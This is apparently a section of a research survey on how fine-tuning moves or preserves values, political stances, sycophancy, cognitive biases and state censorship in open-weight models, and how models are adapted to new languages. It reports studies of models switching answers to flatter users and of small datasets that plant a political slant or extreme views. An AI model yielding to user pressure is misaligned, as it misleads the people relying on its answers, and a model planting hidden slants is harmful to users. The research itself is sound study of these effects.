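A reversed stance may also be fragile. Liu and colleagues took models with two stages of training and halved the weight changes from the second stage. When that stage had turned a Republican preference into a Democratic one, 59% of the Democratic answers switched back, compared with at most 1% when both stages had favoured the same party. In models with three stages, further training on 40 examples with the other party's answers, all on different questions, switched 62% to 83% of answers if the model's preference had changed sides, compared with 25% to 28% if it had not. Someone who fine-tunes such a derivative further could therefore undo its new stance without intending to.

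### Preferences that travel with task data

Fine-tuners often have a larger model write their training examples, as ai-sherpa did with Claude for the dream-commentary model. Even examples that contain no opinions can carry some of the larger model's preferences. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on commonsense, general knowledge and arithmetic. They then trained smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on these answers.

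The students came to differ in the same direction as their teachers on every dataset, but only slightly. The teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 points apart on average, while the students' were 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, or 2% to 9% as much. These teachers also had much stronger preferences than an ordinary chatbot is likely to have.

Option numbers may again explain part of the transfer. On the commonsense questions, which have two numbered options, paired teachers differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose "1". But option numbers can't explain all of it, since the preferences also passed through arithmetic solutions that the teachers wrote out in full. The effect would matter most for generated datasets that many projects reuse.

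### Siblings from one base

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to change an answer to suit the user, in 741 released checkpoints from 30 lines of development. The test uses 240 short moral accounts, including one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers insert a verdict, such as "wrong", as the model's first answer. The user then expresses confidence in the opposite verdict, and the model answers again. To measure how often the model would have switched anyway, the researchers replace the user's opinion with a neutral remark.

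Hermes 3, a fine-tune by the start-up Nous Research, and Meta's own instruct model both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut account, the user's opinion raised the probability of a switch from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai also measured how much a checkpoint helps predict where a finished model will yield to pressure, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict. For Tülu 3 8B, the Allen Institute's fine-tune of the same base, the model's own checkpoint after preference optimization removed 85% of the remaining error, while a sibling model from the same base removed 19%. At 70 billion parameters, 90% of the accounts selected using Tülu 3's own checkpoint were among the fifth where the finished model yielded most, compared with 50% using a sibling and 20% by random guessing.

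Most of the pretrained bases already yielded to users, and later training changed the average amount of yielding by a median of 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down. Two fine-tunes of the same base can therefore have similar overall sycophancy scores but yield on different questions.

This is moderately good news for variety among fine-tunes, since a shared base did not make the siblings interchangeable. But Tülu, Hermes and Meta's model all had long post-training. Models that the Allen Institute trained from the OLMo 3 base with reinforcement learning alone stayed much closer to the base, and a small adapter on top of an instruct model probably also stays close to its parent. Siblings that yield to pressure on different questions may also still share the same political positions when nobody pushes them.

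### Models with a deliberate slant

Deliberately giving a model a political slant is fairly easy. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), a researcher made RightWingGPT by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 31,848 short texts (6.8 million tokens). The model moved to the right on all four political tests in the study. *PoliTune* (2024) moved two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to the right and also trained a left-leaning version. Question-and-answer examples worked well for producing the slant, but unstructured text was inefficient.

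Later work shifted a model's views with far less data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible but leaned right in one version of the data and left in another. Each model moved in the direction of its training data even on subjects the data didn't cover, such as criminal justice and the environment. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted it the same way, but less.

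The researchers also scored answers for extreme political content on a scale from 0 to 1. On prompts that test for hard-right views, GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 before fine-tuning and 0.28 after training on the right-leaning economics data. Training on 100 answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative, working-class country fan, raised the score to 0.65. Many of these prompts push the model towards extreme statements, but the music model also gave extreme answers 51% of the time on open questions about its opinion of various groups, compared with 0% for the original model.

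Part of the change in these models looks like a greater readiness to say extreme things of any kind. The right-leaning economics model scored 0.31 on prompts that probe hard-left views, up from 0.11 and not far below the left-leaning model's 0.37. The same economics answers had a weaker effect when written in ordinary assistant style. Even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

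Graham and colleagues reproduced the main effect in Google's Gemma 3 using LoRA. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that stances spread between topics in small Llama and Qwen models, and proposes a way to limit this during training.

Fine-tuning does not always affect a model's views on unrelated subjects in a predictable way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to support either coastal or southern American sports teams. It preregistered the prediction that one model would become more liberal and the other more conservative. The two models answered most of the nine political questions similarly, with no clear lean either way, though both occasionally gave radical answers. Favourite teams may be a weaker political signal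 than views on taxation.

Ordinary fine-tuners therefore can't assume that a small dataset will leave a model's values unchanged. One of the datasets Graham and colleagues used to produce a political shift had just 50 examples of workplace advice, the same number of examples that ai-sherpa used.

### Where value tests mislead

The format of a test can determine whether a model looks partisan. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's instruct version. The base model took sides, though not always the same one, continuing a sentence on abortion access in favor of abortion rights and one on public health insurance against the policy. The instruct version consistently gave balanced or descriptive answers.

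Other studies find that the same kind of training makes models more partisan. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that instruction tuning moved three families of open-weight models leftward. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the partisan pattern in Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B to instruction tuning.

Tam suggests that the type of question can explain such disagreements. Many political tests require the model to agree or disagree with a statement, so it cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides. A model that is balanced in open conversation may lean left when it has to choose. Both results can be correct, but the open answers are closer to what most users see. Results also depend on which test is used. *Only a Little to the Left* found that the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, rated several models differently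 from a measure based on survey research.

Tam also found that the instruct model still represents partisan differences internally, although training has largely stopped them from affecting its output. Fine-tuning such a model to speak in a partisan voice may therefore revive something it learned in pretraining rather than teach it anything new.

Small changes in a question's layout can also change a model's answers. Liu and colleagues asked three ordinary instruct models their questions in five layouts. When the options were in reverse order, the models' answers differed from those they gave in another layout on 47% to 51% of questions, on average. A difference of a few points between a derivative and its parent therefore means little unless it appears across several layouts.

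Free-text answers avoid the problem of option numbers, but they have to be classified, usually by another model. Bhatia and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two team members on 100 answers and found 92% agreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers. Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge how extreme the answers from versions of itself were, which is less reassuring, but they found the same pattern across topics in a separate test with two fixed options and no judge.

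Most of the training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is about the size hobbyists usually work with. The results from GPT-4.1 suggest that size alone does not protect a model's values, but there is much less evidence on how far fine-tuning moves the largest open-weight models.

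## What a base model passes on to its descendants

Fine-tuners who train a model on preferences usually penalize it for moving away from the starting model. Without this penalty, the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The penalty also makes the result depend on the starting model, and a short formula describes how much.

### Why the starting model still matters after training

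Training of this kind looks for the model π that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty:

E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x,y) is the reward, a number that scores the answer. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_base, and β sets how much that distance costs. The solution is

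π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

In words, the trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is proportional to the starting model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward. The sign ∝ means that one still has to scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose two base models can answer a question with either "freedom" or "love". The first says "love" 20% of the time and the second 80%. A developer trains both with a reward that scores "love" 0.2 higher than "freedom", and sets β to 0.1. The odds of "love" then rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, in both models:

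First base: (20/80) × 7.4 = 1.85, or 65% "love"

Second base: (80/20) × 7.4 = 29.6, or 97% "love"

Both models have moved in the same direction, but their odds still differ by a factor of 16. If the reward had scored the two words equally, neither model would have changed. If the rewards differed by 0.6, both models would say "love" more than 99% of the time, and few users would notice that they came from different bases.

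The formula describes perfectly completed training and treats each prompt separately. Real training stops earlier, and all prompts share the same weights, so a change meant for one question can affect the answers to others. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, which may help explain why it moved stances so easily in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

### Reward models have base models too

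The base can also influence the result through the reward, r, which developers often get from a reward model. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models keep preferences from the language models they started as.

The researchers took ten leading open-weight reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, from a public ranking called RewardBench. They wrote 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead, and had each model score words from a psychological dictionary as answers. Some were agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"). Others were communion words, which concern relationships ("love",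 "family", "friendship").

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual values) was 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be above a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a good deal.

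Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five kinds of moral concern, gave less clear results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words relatively high as both the best and the worst thing may simply be more likely to use those words, whether or not it values authority.

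To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to 82 nouns. They found the same split in the instruct models and in the pretrained bases. They also compared every Llama 3 instruct model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 instruct model. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, so the split is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. The gap generally grew with size.

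### How much preference data it takes

The public reward models differ in their training as well as their bases, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and data for both. With 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. They also tried various amounts of data from another collection, and closing most of the gap took about 100,000 pairs.

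That is far more than a hobby project usually has. The figure also applies only to one pair of bases and to agency and communion. Reward models that the researchers made from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from both of the others after 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, Qwen's gap seemed to widen.

The largest gap after heavy training is between two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. That team's method includes a term that preserves the model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this term may also preserve the base model's preferences, but they did not test it separately. The amount of data alone therefore matters less than one might conclude from the figure of 100,000.

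These rankings are weak evidence of how a chatbot would discuss a topic such as family policy. They cover only single-word answers to one kind of question, which leave no room for reasons or qualifications. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar preferences in answers of several words, but those answers came from a search procedure rather than ordinary conversation. The researchers found that the scores depend on the base model, but they did not train chatbots with the ten reward models to see whether users would notice a difference. Given the formula, chatbots trained on those scores plausibly inherit part of the difference between bases, but this is an inference.

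If so, a model can have an ancestor that Hugging Face's family trees do not record. Someone who trains a Qwen model with a Llama-based reward model will list only Qwen as the parent.

### Different bases, same training

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested chat models in situations where honesty competes with kindness, such as telling a friend what you thought of a cake. The model is told how many stars out of five the speaker would give the cake, then chooses one of eight phrases (four descriptions and their negations). People in the original psychological study often called a one-star cake "not amazing", which hints at the truth and saves face.

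The researchers explain these choices with a weighted sum:

U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf is how well a phrase conveys the speaker's real opinion, U_soc is how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre is how well it presents the speaker as striking a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The three weights ω are estimated from the phrases a model picks.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO, for eight combinations in all. With every dataset and method, the Qwen models gave more weight to information and less to presentation than the Llama models did. UltraFeedback generally pushed models towards information, and HH-RLHF towards kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two bases did not converge.

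The study attributes the lasting difference to the base model and its pretraining data, a stronger conclusion than its design supports. Both starting points were instruct models, so the difference could just as well come from Alibaba's and Meta's post-training. Training also lasted only one pass through the data. For hobbyists who start from an instruct model, though, the practical result is the same wherever the difference came from.

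One result fits the idea that reward models also pass on preferences. With PPO, all the models showed a similar balance between honesty and kindness, while with DPO the Qwen models leaned much further towards honesty. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which Christian and colleagues list as Llama-based. Sharing a reward model could have made the two families more similar on this measure, although Murthy and colleagues did not test that.

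*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a cleaner design, swapping training data between two pretrained bases: OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute, and T5-11B, an older Google model. It trains each base on both of two instruction datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, and tests the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. The test for anchoring, for example, first asks the model whether to allocate more than 74% of a budget, then measures how much this raises the figure the model chooses.

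The models' patterns of bias grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. A silhouette score is 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and about 0 when they overlap completely. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even the highest score is low, so the base model predicts only part of a model's pattern of bias.

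Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in six community fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. This is some of the best evidence that inheritance occurs in models people actually publish, although the sample is small and the study measured cognitive biases rather than political views. Hardly anyone fine-tunes a model to change how it reacts to an anchor, so these biases show what happens to a trait that the training data mostly don't address.

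### Moral concepts inside the model

Other researchers look for values in a model's internal activity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pretrained base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with their instruct versions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

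As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction for loyalty, for example, the researchers averaged the activations for short scenarios about loyalty and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty scored higher along that direction than other posts. Adding the direction to a model's activations while it was answering shifted its moral judgments in predictable ways.

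Yu and colleagues conclude that this structure arises in pretraining and that post-training rewires parts of it. A fine-tuner therefore starts with a model that already distinguishes loyalty from fairness, and can build on that distinction without having to teach it. Inheriting the distinction does not mean inheriting a preference for either value, since a model needs a concept of authority whether it defends authority or attacks it.

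### Do models spring back?

Some researchers have argued that models not only keep traces of pretraining but tend to return to it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, called this elasticity and compared it to springs in a row:

F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

F is the force on the springs, |D| is the size of a dataset, and ΔKL is how far the model has moved from that dataset's distribution. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one. The very large pretraining dataset acts like a very stiff spring, and a small fine-tuning dataset acts like a soft one. Further training should therefore disturb what the model learned from fine-tuning much more than what it learned from pretraining.

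In one experiment, researchers saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training a model back toward an earlier checkpoint was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the training loss, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In a second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Positivity or safety fell faster, and ended up lower, in the models that had seen more positive or safe examples. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

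In the second experiment, the new examples themselves taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment does not isolate a pull towards pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a different, mathematical explanation, in which how easily a behaviour reverses depends on how strong it is and how narrow the model's range of answers has become. Bad behaviour should then be as easy to reverse as good behaviour. The paper also reports that models relearned a lost behaviour faster than they had first learned it. Earlier fine-tuning must therefore leave traces, which we would not expect if models simply returned to their pretrained behaviour.

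Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for elasticity in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained two instruct models on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either examples that would change the weights a lot or ones that would change them moderately. Training on the large-change examples left the models closer to their pretrained bases. Qwen2.5-7B's KL divergence from its base was 0.14 with the large-change examples and 0.18 with the moderate ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.51 and 0.68.

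Many of the high-impact examples called for very short answers, which clash with an assistant's wordy style, so part of the apparent return to pretraining may be a change of format. The researchers also checked whether these examples pushed the weights toward the pretrained base, and found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41. Later work generally supports the observation that further training easily undoes fine-tuning, but gives weaker support to the idea that the model always returns to its pretrained state.

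### What a pretrained base already contains

Returning to the pretrained base would not always mean returning to a model trained only on plain web text, either. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, added instruction data and reasoning traces late in Olmo 3's pretraining, so its "pretrained" checkpoint had already been trained on examples of assistant behaviour.

This makes it harder to say where a value comes from. The preference for "love" that Christian and colleagues find in Gemma's pretrained base could come from web text, Google's filters or assistant-style examples that Google added. Fine-tuners who choose a pretrained base to avoid a company's editorial choices may therefore inherit some of them.

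A model can also have another company's model as an ancestor through machine-written training data, as ai-sherpa's dream-commentary model does with Claude. According to *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), the model card for one of Nvidia's models lists post-training data that Nvidia generated with models from Chinese developers.

### Topics sensitive to Beijing

Political omissions are a useful test of inheritance because researchers can count them and partly know their origin. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and register a service before launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

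A company can comply with content rules by filtering what goes in and out of its own app, or by training the model itself to avoid a subject. Filters stay on the company's servers, but *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that restrictions in the weights carry over to every copy and fine-tune. Its experiments on ten models could not distinguish the effects of filtering from those of training.

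DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had restrictions in its weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly but that none of three models from OpenAI and Meta treated as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of its responses to these prompts. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer that praised China or repeated the official position, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China.

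The researchers put the same prompts to several of R1's relatives:

| Model | Relation to R1 | Refusals and stock answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, four sizes | Qwen weights trained on R1's outputs | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, two sizes | Llama weights trained on R1's outputs | 0.15% to 0.25% |
| R1 1776 | R1's own weights, trained further by Perplexity | 0% |

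R1 would score 100%, because the researchers kept only prompts that it failed to answer. That selection makes every other model look better by comparison, and V3 may well avoid questions that R1 answers. Even so, the low figures for the distilled models are striking, because they were trained on R1's outputs and four of them also have weights from Alibaba, which must also follow the same rules.

The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples for these models contained very few political questions. Naseh and colleagues tested how many censored examples are needed to make a model censor its answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the model gave censored responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30, it did so for 95.5%. Its mathematics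 and science scores hardly fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change. The censorship also spread to other subjects sensitive in China. Distillation can therefore pass on censorship with only a few censored examples, but hardly does so without them.

### What R1 1776 changed

R1 1776 is the best-documented attempt to remove these restrictions from a Chinese model. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. According to the model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and other models to look for evasive or sanitized answers. Naseh and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested the model independently and found no refusals or stock answers in 10,030 prompts.

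The content of the answers changed too. When asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 gave an answer that avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776's answer covered possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks, according to eWeek.

R1 1776's greater willingness to answer did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. When Naseh and colleagues managed to get full answers from the original R1, they asked two OpenAI models to choose the more factual answer from each pair, one by R1 and one by R1 1776. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer 58% of the time and o3 chose it 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges also make mistakes, but the comparison suggests that R1 had kept much of the relevant knowledge and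 that Perplexity's training mainly changed whether the model used it.

Hobbyists may have achieved something similar earlier. In June 2024, Willison (2024) shared another developer's informal tests, in which Dolphin, a series of community fine-tunes of Alibaba's Qwen 2, seemed to show little or no censorship. Informal tests can mislead, though, because answers can change with the wording of the question. When the same developer asked Qwen 2 about Taiwan's "political status", he got the Chinese government's position, but when he simply asked about Taiwan, the answer described it as self-governing since 1949.

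### What remains when a model stops refusing

Counting refusals misses biases in the answers themselves. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* examined models that community members had altered to stop them refusing. The altered models still had a bias about Taiwan that depended on the script the user wrote in. Users who pick such a model because it is advertised as uncensored could easily mistake its willingness to answer for neutrality.

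Some of this may go back to pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5's pretrained base to reproduce the instruct model's activations on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive Chinese ones, more than on any other group of prompts. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such break, so the cause in Qwen's case seems to be Alibaba's post-training. But the same subjects also ranked in the top 5% for a DeepSeek pretrained base. The paper takes the Qwen result as a sign of deliberate design, but activations can't establish intent or show what the models would write.

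American base models have this problem too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* cites an earlier study in which 15 of 17 chat models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in the two languages. A likely cause is Chinese-language training text, much of it written under censorship. If so, replacing Qwen with Llama would remove Alibaba's post-training but not the slant that comes from the training text.

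### What moves and what stays

The traits that persist tend to be those that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, which mostly explains why they survive even though a few hundred examples can move a model's politics. Fine-tuning moved stances on immigration or abortion when the examples took a position on those subjects. Perplexity's training removed R1's stock answers because it covered the topics on which R1 gave them. By contrast, ordinary instruction data contains little about anchoring, and preference data seldom includes a choice between love and freedom.

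The first half of that rule has strong experimental support, but the second half is an inference with clear exceptions. In Graham and colleagues' work, answers about economics changed a model's views on criminal justice, and answers about country music made it politically extreme. The Taiwan examples also spread to other Chinese subjects. Traits therefore only tend to stay unchanged, probably most reliably when the new data are bland and far removed from the trait. Even then, the evidence comes mainly from cognitive biases and word preferences in a few small models, not from political positions.

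A direct test would be to fine-tune several base models on the same data and ask each the same contested questions before and after, including some on subjects the data don't cover. If the rule is right, the differences between models should shrink on the subjects the data cover and remain on the others. None of these studies ran this test for political stances. With small models and adapters, each training run would cost only a few dollars.

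## Giving a base model a new language and culture

A few hundred examples can change a model's stance on immigration because they focus on that one topic. A language or culture involves many more topics, from court procedure and school exams to proverbs and table manners. Public projects in Singapore, Japan and elsewhere therefore usually begin with continued pretraining on billions of tokens of new text before fine-tuning the model.

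### Choosing the base and its tokenizer

A developer who picks a base model also gets its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Tokenizers built mainly from English or Chinese text cut other languages into small fragments, so the text takes more computation to process and less of it fits into the model's context window. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) adapted a small Gemma 4 model to Armenian. The team chose Gemma because its tokenizer uses an average of 4.15 tokens per Armenian word, compared with 5.31 for Qwen3.5 and 12.2 for Llama 3.1. The team's own tokenizer, trained on Armenian news, uses only 1.48. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which presents a family of Hebrew models, reports a similar check made before the team settled on bases from Mistral, Nvidia and Alibaba.

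One remedy is to add new tokens. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. A new token has none, so the developer must choose starting values, often averages of existing embeddings. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes the first Swallow model, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 2 whose developers extended the vocabulary before continuing its training. According to AIST, a Japanese research institute that helped develop Swallow, they added 16,000 Japanese tokens.

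Adding tokens can also make a model worse. Arakelyan and colleagues tested this on an even smaller Gemma 4 model, trained on 2 billion tokens. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of text, which allows a fair comparison between tokenizers. Lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.448. Training lowered this to 0.387 with the model's own tokenizer, but raised it to 0.628 with 8,000 new Armenian tokens. Two billion tokens were apparently too few for the model to learn the new embeddings. A longer run or better starting values might have changed the result.

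Keeping the old tokenizer also has drawbacks. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer for its newest models, described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). It produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, and the developers suspect that this limits how much further data can help. Continuing the old tokenizer's own training can extend its vocabulary better than adding tokens from a separate tokenizer. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compared the two methods by adding 16,000 tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary. Continued training compressed Azerbaijani text 22.4% better, but the two methods performed almost equally on Arabic.

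Some developers also have no pretrained base model to start from. OpenAI didn't release one for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, so the Japanese team Swallow LLM had to build *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) by continuing to train OpenAI's finished assistant.

### Keeping what the model already knows

A model that trains only on new text gets worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is replay, mixing in text similar to the base model's original training data. For the third version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (*SEA-LION*, 2025) compared mixtures in trial runs of 10 billion tokens each. They chose 55% Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% code for the full run of 200 billion tokens.

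The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start, hold it steady, and lower it at the end so that the weights settle. Ng and colleagues raised it to 10⁻⁵ over the first 10% of the run and lowered it to 10⁻⁷ over the last 10%. AI Singapore left out the final decrease in version 4.8 to keep the weights easier to change in post-training.

The Armenian project shows how much these choices matter. Arakelyan and colleagues trained the same Gemma 4 model five times, each time on 10 billion tokens, of which 20% were English text and 5% were code. In two runs, the rest was Armenian news. In the other three, the researchers replaced some of the news with mathematics and science problems, mostly translated into Armenian, which made up 6% of the whole mixture. Two of these three runs drew on about 30% of the project's problem collection, and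 the third drew on all of it.

| Armenian text | Peak learning rate | Grammar | Reading comprehension | Questions about Armenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 98.9% | 61.9% | 41.6% |
| News | 10⁻⁴ | 99.5% | 40.7% | 33.5% |
| News | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.4% | 55.0% | 43.6% |
| News and problems | 10⁻⁴ | 99.5% | 59.0% | 39.1% |
| News and problems | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.2% | 71.6% | 45.6% |
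| News and problems (full collection) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Training on news alone at the higher learning rate made the model slightly more grammatical but much worse at answering questions about a text, despite the replay. A lower learning rate recovered two thirds of that drop, and adding the problems turned it into a gain. However, each row is a single run, and the four-point gain on questions about Armenia is within the margin of error.

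Some of what the model lost may have been skill at answering exam questions. News articles contain few questions with answers, while the added problems consist almost entirely of them, and Arakelyan and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. A Japanese experiment suggests that format does matter. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.3 Swallow* (2025) reports training Llama 3 8B on 50 billion tokens of Japanese text in several versions. Ordinary web text raised the score on a test of questions about Japan from 40.0 to 56.3. The most educational tenth of that text raised it to 59.9, and the same kind of text rewritten as questions and answers raised it to 63.5. Programming scores fell with every version.

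Google's Gemma 2 27B did the rewriting, so even the "local" text used to train a Japanese model can come partly from another company's model. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects the adapted model's values.

### Turning the model back into an assistant

Continued pretraining also makes a model worse at following instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 77.0 on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. Judging by Ng and colleagues' figures, continued pretraining cut this to about 59. A first round of SFT, on 9.5 million mostly English examples, raised it to 62.9, and a second round, on 7.3 million examples mostly in Southeast Asian languages, raised it to 78.8. Models from Google and Alibaba generated 5 million of the second-round examples.

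A cheaper method needs no training. The developer subtracts the weights of the company's pretrained base from those of its instruct model, and adds the difference, often called a chat vector, to the adapted model:

W_new = W_adapted + (W_instruct − W_base)

This works only if all the models come from the same family, because their weights have to correspond one to one. According to Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), the Japanese model QwQ Bakeneko got its reasoning ability this way after only 18 billion tokens of continued pretraining, and it did well on questions about Japan. *BYOL* (2026) similarly restores general abilities in models for small languages by merging the adapted model with the multilingual one it came from, and presents the return of the original safety behaviour as an advantage. But a weight difference from an instruct model contains everything the company taught in post-training,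 presumably including how to handle disputed questions. Developers who want a different outlook would have to check which of these behaviours came back.

### What fine-tuning can do on its own

SFT is good at teaching form, such as register, format and which language to answer in. After SFT, 72% of the characters in Llama 3.3 Swallow's answers on a Japanese conversation test were Japanese, which its developers consider about right for a test that includes code. SFT can also teach stated norms, the same way it teaches political stances. If the examples include the norm that Indians avoid eating with the left hand, the model can learn to repeat it.

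The Thai company SCB 10X has adapted existing models to Thai through continued pretraining. Pipatanakul, Jirabovonvisut and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Typhoon* because Thai text was scarce and they wanted to build on what an existing model already knew. In *Typhoon 2*, Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama 3 and Qwen2 on a mixture of English and Thai text.

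In their more recent *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) tested how far post-training can go on a small budget. They turned pretrained models into Thai assistants using 340,000 SFT examples, only 40,000 of which were for Thai. A large Qwen model wrote the Thai answers. In a second stage, the student model learned from a teacher model's probabilities for each token, partly on text the student had written. Training the 8-billion-parameter version took about two days on eight H100s, or roughly $770 at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier Thai training, because the model started from ThaiLLM-8B, which had already been adapted to Thai.

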